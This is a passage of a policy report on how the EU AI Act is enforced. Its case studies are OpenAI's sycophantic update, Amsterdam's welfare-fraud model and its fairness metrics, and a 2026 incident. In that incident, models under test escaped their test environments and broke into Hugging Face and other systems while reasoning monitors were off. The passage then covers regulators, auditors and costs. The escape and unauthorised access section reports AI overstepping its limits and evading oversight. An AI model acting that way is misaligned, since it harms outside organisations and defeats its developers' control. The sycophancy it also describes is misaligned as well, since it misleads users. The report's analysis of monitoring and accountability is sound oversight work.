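OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the figures look good. It also planned trials with volunteers in some cases, and said it would announce even small updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

This history relies on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI first attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback, and did not mention the testers' doubts. Willison (2025), a technology blogger, called that explanation "relatively thin", but compared the fuller one of 2 May to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The AI Act would not necessarily have required OpenAI to publish either explanation, because general conversation is not a use listed in Annex III and flattery alone is not one of the harms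 that make an incident serious.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2019, Amsterdam's city government began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, so a wrong flag can harm even an applicant who eventually receives the benefit. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of faulty applications and treat different groups fairly.

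Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes a joint investigation by three newsrooms, reports that Amsterdam's welfare model used 15 characteristics and avoided gender, nationality and age. The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, asked the city to stop, arguing that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent.

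The city first ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Staff then re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The table shows how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, using percentages from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

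| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 530 | 346 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 177 | 137 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33% | 40% |

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the number of people wrongly flagged per 1,000 applicants across groups. The model was biased against non-Dutch people by that measure, but against Dutch people when measured by the share of flags that were wrong. If groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, an imperfect model generally cannot be fair by every such measure at once.

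To correct the bias, the data team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among those that had not, they did the reverse. After retraining, the two groups were almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the correction might still leave some people worse off, such as women with a migration background.

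The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations than before, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

The city's evidence of the new bias was not overwhelming. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. With shares of 20% and 24.4%, it would do so about one time in thirty. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He and others on the team wanted about another year to test and improve it. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible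 for social affairs in the city government, ended the project in late November 2023.

Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold for a flag was probably too low for live applications, and that the city could easily have raised it. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, while the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients. This accounts for part of the failure, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. In both respects, the test on past applications was a poor guide to what happened a year later.

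Amsterdam had two advantages over the maker of the CV-sorter. It built and used the model itself, so no customer could withhold the results. Its measure of fairness also depended only on people the model had flagged, and investigators soon learned whether those flags were right. A hiring tool's most important mistakes are harder to detect because they concern people the employer never meets.

The newsrooms' later review shows that an outside audit can find bias the deployer did not check for. The city could not lawfully hand over personal records, so it ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned only totals. These showed that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, and that the correction for nationality had widened this gap. However, the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, and the reviewers had to trust that the totals were genuine.

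The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Stopping the model may therefore have replaced the model's bias with a similar one that nobody was measuring as closely. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but postponed it several times.

A similar model would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act, because Annex III covers systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits. The city would then be both provider and deployer and would carry out the conformity assessment itself.

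### The attacks by models under test

In summer 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. OpenAI's models accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting platform, and Anthropic's accessed those of three organisations. The timeline for OpenAI's models comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

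| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees early warning signs |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident; it later resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the intrusion public |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
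| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own models were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

The victim therefore noticed and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its models had carried it out. The team that saw the signs in May had not made their significance clear to the managers who handled the problems in July. OpenAI already monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in these tests.

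OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so a test on the same incident is likely to overstate how well they work. The test also does not show how many false alarms staff would have had to handle in an ordinary week.

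OpenAI now requires monitoring of the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also paused some training, restricted models' access to the internet, and clarified who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run.

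### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) discloses the terms. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

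OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the reviewers examined came from its last week. The reviewers were to answer seven questions about how the models behaved, reasoned and worked together. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report, the agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach extended, how well OpenAI had investigated it, or whether the planned remedies would work.

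OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators negotiated wording to describe what OpenAI removed. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version.

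Critics said an investigation on these terms should not be called independent. They objected that three people had too little time and too narrow a brief, and could not question the model mainly responsible. OpenAI had shut that model off from its own researchers too. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some critics wanted investigators to have powers like those of aviation accident investigators, who do not need the airline's permission.

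The investigators reply that the arrangement sets an "excellent precedent". OpenAI gave them access while its own inquiry was still under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted records and supplied more data on request. Their explanation of the models' behaviour also differs somewhat from OpenAI's, so they did more than endorse the company's account. However, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say these concerns influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

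The defence is a convincing reason to prefer this investigation to none, but it is less convincing on scope. A regulator would most want to know whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and whether its remedies will work, and the agreement excluded both questions. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so their work does not confirm the report's claims on these points. By refusing a fee, they removed one conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment addressed, but OpenAI still chose them and could decide whether to invite them again.

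According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper, independent investigation.

### Notice to the AI Office and the Commission's questions

Bastians and Herbosch note that OpenAI also disclosed the incident to the AI Office. An unsigned online article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before their incidents became public. If so, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of discovering its models' role, inside the five days that the Code of Practice allows for a serious cybersecurity breach.

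The days before OpenAI detected the attack did not count as delay, so its notice could be prompt without being early. The signs in May were at most a near miss, which companies generally do not have to report.

Before 2 August, the Commission could not compel either company to answer. Both first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that these requests are the first of three powers that the Act arranges in order of severity.

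Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said in Dublin on 14 October that the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". She did not name the companies. These subjects matter because the outside investigators had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards. In November the Commission sent both companies the further questions mentioned earlier.

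That month, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders to ask that the Commission do more than ask questions. Uuk reports that they want it to use all its powers if necessary, from evaluating models to imposing fines and removing models from the market. They also want the Union to be able to verify what companies say, because the strictest duties rest largely on companies' own declarations. The incident supports the request for verification, since even an honest declaration from OpenAI in mid-July would have been wrong.

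Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. The proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not in itself mean that either company had broken the law.

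### Whether the Act covers models still under test

Both companies were testing their models internally when the incidents happened, and lawyers disagree on whether the Act applies at that stage. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as the main legal question in the cases.

The companies have strong arguments based on the Act's text. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The Article 2(8) exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so an accidental escape hardly fits it.

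The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested getting around this by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 offers some support, because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's *development*, as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would add little if the duty never covered anything before release. The companies can answer that Article 55 binds only providers of models that meet the definition, and that an unreleased research model does not meet it.

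The answer may differ between OpenAI's two models. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released. Most of the rest came from a model OpenAI never intended to release. The Commission has a good case for asking whether OpenAI considered the incident when assessing GPT-5.6 Sol's risks. Its case looks much weaker for the internal model, although that model did most of the damage.

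Bastians and Herbosch hold that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not require reports of future ones. If a similar attack involved only a model that its developer never released, the developer could argue that it had no obligations to the AI Office. Exempting unreleased models makes sense for ordinary research, because a university should not need a compliance department to try out a model. It makes less sense for tests that can harm outsiders, since the harm is the same whether or not the model is released.

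### Why three cases give no failure rate

Each of these cases is known because someone noticed a failure, investigated it and published an account, so they are not a random sample of AI systems. Organisations that look for faults are more likely to publish such accounts. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Neither could have discovered a bias as Amsterdam did, so a simple count of published failures would make Amsterdam, the most careful of the three, look the worst.

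More cases alone would not show how often such failures occur. METR has documented dozens of incidents in which AI agents acted against their developers' intentions, but calculating a rate also requires the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. The detection delays in these cases are probably shorter than is typical, because failures that go unnoticed for years do not appear in case reports.

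A single case can still disprove a general claim. Amsterdam's pilot shows that a model can pass a bias test and then be biased in a different way in use. OpenAI's update shows that users can like a version that the company soon has to withdraw. Detailed accounts also reveal causes that a monitoring plan can address, such as a monitor that nobody switched on for internal tests.

The early warnings are harder to interpret. In each case someone had raised a concern or seen a sign of trouble beforehand, but this doesn't establish that organisations should always stop a launch after a warning, because testers may also have doubts before launches that go well. Suppose 1 launch in 20 goes badly, and testers have doubts before 90% of bad launches and 30% of good ones. In 1,000 launches, they would doubt 45 bad ones and 285 good ones, so only about one warning in seven would precede a failure. Stopping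 might still be right if a failure would be serious and a delay would do little harm. To find its real figures, OpenAI would have to record its testers' doubts about every update, including those that caused no trouble.

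## Surveys, interviews and counts of capacity

When the software firm reports its faulty CV-sorter in June 2028, a national authority will have seven days to respond. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance authorities and a *notifying authority*, which designates and supervises notified bodies, but most missed the deadline.

### National authorities

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of public documents, found that a week before the deadline, 13 of the 27 EU member states had announced no authorities and 21 had not submitted an implementing law. Agencies in France were reportedly competing for the new powers, Luxembourg's parliament was still examining a bill, and an early election had slowed Germany down.

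The Future of Life Institute counted again on 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline:

| Status | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of authority named (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| A bill, an announcement or only one authority (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
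| Neither named (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Of the 13 states that had announced nothing in July 2025, only Hungary and Malta had finished. Italy was the only one of the EU's five most populous countries to have finished. Poland's lower house had passed its bill six days before the count, and Germany's bill was still waiting for parliament.

Official records show even less progress. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists member states' single points of contact, the authorities that deal with the public and with other countries. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found eight contacts on the list in March. There were still eight in April, three of them awaiting a final national decision. Denmark and Finland were missing, although both already had laws in force that named their authorities.

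Denmark's position is unclear for another reason. The Future of Life Institute counts a Danish law as naming a national supervisor, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August, a year after that law, that the country had not yet named one. Both could be right if the law covers only some of the Act's rules.

The most recent count, in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), looks better. It had mapped 72 bodies in 30 countries by 1 September, including Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. These bodies include 41 market surveillance authorities and 28 notifying authorities, but some countries have many. Finland, Ireland and Slovenia have 13 notifying authorities between them, so if the map includes all 13, at most 18 of the 30 countries have one. The map may also include bodies that governments only expect to appoint,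 because it describes Austria, Belgium and Estonia as having a central authority, and none of them had formally appointed one as of June.

All 27 EU member states have named the bodies that protect fundamental rights. These bodies have to request providers' documents through their country's market surveillance authority. In June, Belgium had 20 such bodies but no market surveillance authority to take their requests.

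Even a complete list would be weak evidence of capacity. New York had an enforcement department from the start, but the department missed most of the potential problems that the State Comptroller's staff later found in the same audits. The Act requires national authorities to have adequate money, staff and technical resources, but none of these counts measures them.

### Notified bodies

An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to the notifying authority in the member state where it is based. States without such an authority can't designate any bodies. Few bodies hold a designation under the Act so far. A manufacturer can use a notified body in another member state, so the Union needs enough of them in total rather than one in every country.

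Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, doubts that there will be enough capacity to assess devices. In a statement written before the Omnibus became law, it warned that designation could start only after the Union and the member states had adopted implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave about 19 months for authorities to designate the bodies, and for the bodies then to assess the devices, before the high-risk rules apply to medical devices in August 2028. Team-NB expects bottlenecks towards the end of that period, made worse because the standards are late and assessors have to use more complex procedures as a result.

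Team-NB's members would earn fees from these assessments and benefit from an easier route to designation. But they know how long earlier designations took, and the counts of authorities support their complaint about lost time.

The Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, is meant to speed up designation. A body can apply for designation under both the AI Act and a product law with a single application and a single assessment. It can reuse documents from its existing designations. A body that works under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act. For these joint applications, the product law's notifying authority also acts as the AI Act's notifying authority unless the state chooses another. This should help countries that have been slow to name an authority for the AI Act.

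The main weakness is that the joint procedure is available only where the product law provides for it, and the Omnibus doesn't add it to laws that lack it. The Omnibus helps more immediately by temporarily allowing some existing notified bodies to assess AI before they are designated under the Act.

Neither measure helps a newcomer that wants to assess only biometric systems, because both depend on the laws for regulated products. Yet the biometric rules start in December 2027, eight months before the product rules. If the technical standards are still incomplete then, the maker of the stadium cameras will need a notified body with a full designation under the Act, and may struggle to find one.

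The final text also makes each assessment more demanding because it restores notified bodies' right to examine the data behind AI in regulated products. BSI (2026), a standards and certification group, had asked the legislators for this change. Access to the data makes the assessments more useful but also increases the need for people who understand machine learning.

### The AI Office's staff

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's unit for evaluating general-purpose models had 36 staff a few days before its enforcement powers began. In September, the New York Times put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40 people, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). These figures don't show that the unit is growing, because one is rounded and both come from journalists. The newspaper interviewed more than 20 people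 about AI policy in several countries and also found that tight budgets and staffing had hampered enforcement of the Act.

Whether 36 people are enough depends on their workload. Suppose a thorough evaluation of one model takes six people two months, and the unit spends half its time on evaluations. It could then complete 18 a year. That might cover the main releases of a few developers, but an incident like the attack on Hugging Face could take up much of the unit's remaining time.

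AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech website, reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the number of officials in this unit to 160 by 2030. The article predicts that, until then, companies using AI in areas such as hiring will face checks mainly after complaints. The prediction may prove correct, but the unit's size is weak evidence for it because national authorities will supervise most hiring tools.

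The Omnibus requires the AI Office to have "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the Union's budget procedure. It also gives the Office more systems to supervise. The Office can recover the full cost of its work, including staff costs, from a company that breaks the rules, but it needs staff to find the breach first.

Some of this work depends more on the skills of staff than on their number. Uuk reports that the civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November want the Union to be able to check developers' claims about their computing power use and test results. It takes an engineer to judge whether those figures are plausible, even if a lawyer can request them.

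### How engineers notice failures

Engineers inside companies will do most of the monitoring. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed a non-random sample of 18 engineers who kept machine-learning systems running in fields such as chatbots, self-driving vehicles and finance.

Interviewees repeatedly complained of alert fatigue. Engineers had set up automatic checks on their data and models, but these raised so many false alarms that staff began to ignore them. Calculations about rare failures predict this problem, and the interviews confirm that it occurs in practice. Adding indicators to a monitoring plan can therefore make a team less likely to notice an important alert.

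Many of the engineers also retrained models regularly instead of waiting to detect drift, and kept an older version or a simpler model to fall back on. These habits may work well in an advertising system, where a bad prediction does little harm. For a high-risk system, frequent retraining also creates legal work, because any new version could be a substantial modification.

Interviews like these are good at revealing obstacles that lawmakers may not have foreseen. They cannot show how often monitoring works, since engineers can't describe failures that nobody noticed. A sample of eighteen is also too small to show how common alert fatigue is, and engineers who agree to discuss their methods may work for better-organised companies than most.

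### What auditors say about access and standards

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, compiled a list of 438 people and 189 organisations involved in or close to algorithm auditing. They received 152 replies to an anonymous survey and interviewed ten leading figures. The field had no widely used standards, so claims that a product had been audited were hard to verify. The researchers recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, publication of key findings, and possibly accreditation for auditors.

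Auditors have an interest in compulsory audits, so their support is weak evidence that such audits work. Their accounts of practical difficulties are more informative. In *Auditing Work* (2024), the companion study to the Cornell research on New York's hiring law, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors, even though the law required the audits. The interviewees also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

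Later interviews suggest that these problems also occur outside New York. In *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 people in seven countries. They found that audits seldom included public reporting or a measure of their success, and that auditors struggled with vague rules, too few staff and poor access to data. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2025), Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners and reviewed 435 tools. Many of the tools help evaluate a system, but far fewer help auditors discover harms or hold anyone responsible afterwards.

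The samples are small and probably overlap, because the field is small. Still, auditors in several studies independently describe trouble getting data, and access to data is also the main gap in the Act's rules on cooperation between deployers and providers.

### How ready companies are

Companies' complaints helped delay the high-risk rules. Before proposing the Omnibus, the European Commission held a public consultation, issued a call for evidence, invited companies to describe their experience of applying the Act, and questioned a panel of small firms. It concluded that delays in setting up authorities, a shortage of assessment bodies and missing standards could jeopardise the start of the rules.

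Participants in these surveys and interviews choose to take part, and many would save money if the rules came later. However, independent counts support what they say about authorities. A company's statement that it cannot comply in time is harder to check, because a firm that has not started may give the same answer as one that has tried and failed.

Companies also complained about the duty to ensure that staff understand the AI they use. The legislators accepted that this was a particular burden on smaller firms and weakened the duty. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. A separate provision still requires the supermarket chain to assign competent people to oversee its CV-sorter.

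### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates come from the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. For an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verifying compliance another €3,000 to €7,500. It expected deployers to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where it was needed.

These figures leave out the largest expense for some firms, which is setting up a quality management system. The study behind the proposal, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The maker of the CV-sorter would therefore initially pay roughly €9,000 to €14,500 if it already had a suitable system, and €202,000 to €344,500 if it had none.

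The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, used the study's figures in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) to calculate that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and a small company with a high-risk system up to €400,000. Laurer, Renda and Yeung of CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that this misread their work. They said the costs applied only to high-risk systems, which they put at roughly 5% to 15% of all AI systems, and the highest figures applied only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work.

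The reply is convincing about the misuse of the figures, but the share of high-risk systems is uncertain. In 2023, the German organisation appliedAI assessed 106 AI systems used by companies. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The share in that sample could therefore be from 18% to 58%. The sample was not representative, and the Act's text changed afterwards.

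The Omnibus may reduce the largest cost. It extends the simplified quality management system from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized companies that have no partner or linked companies. The saving depends on guidelines that the Commission must write.

Outside assessment may cost more than the 2021 estimate for verification suggests. Team-NB (2025) told the Commission that assessments are expensive because requirements and their interpretation keep changing, which leaves some companies poorly prepared. Team-NB represents notified bodies, which set the fees and so have an interest in attributing the expense to other causes. But assessors do have to spend longer on incomplete documentation, and companies that prepared for the 2024 rules have since had to check their plans against the Omnibus.
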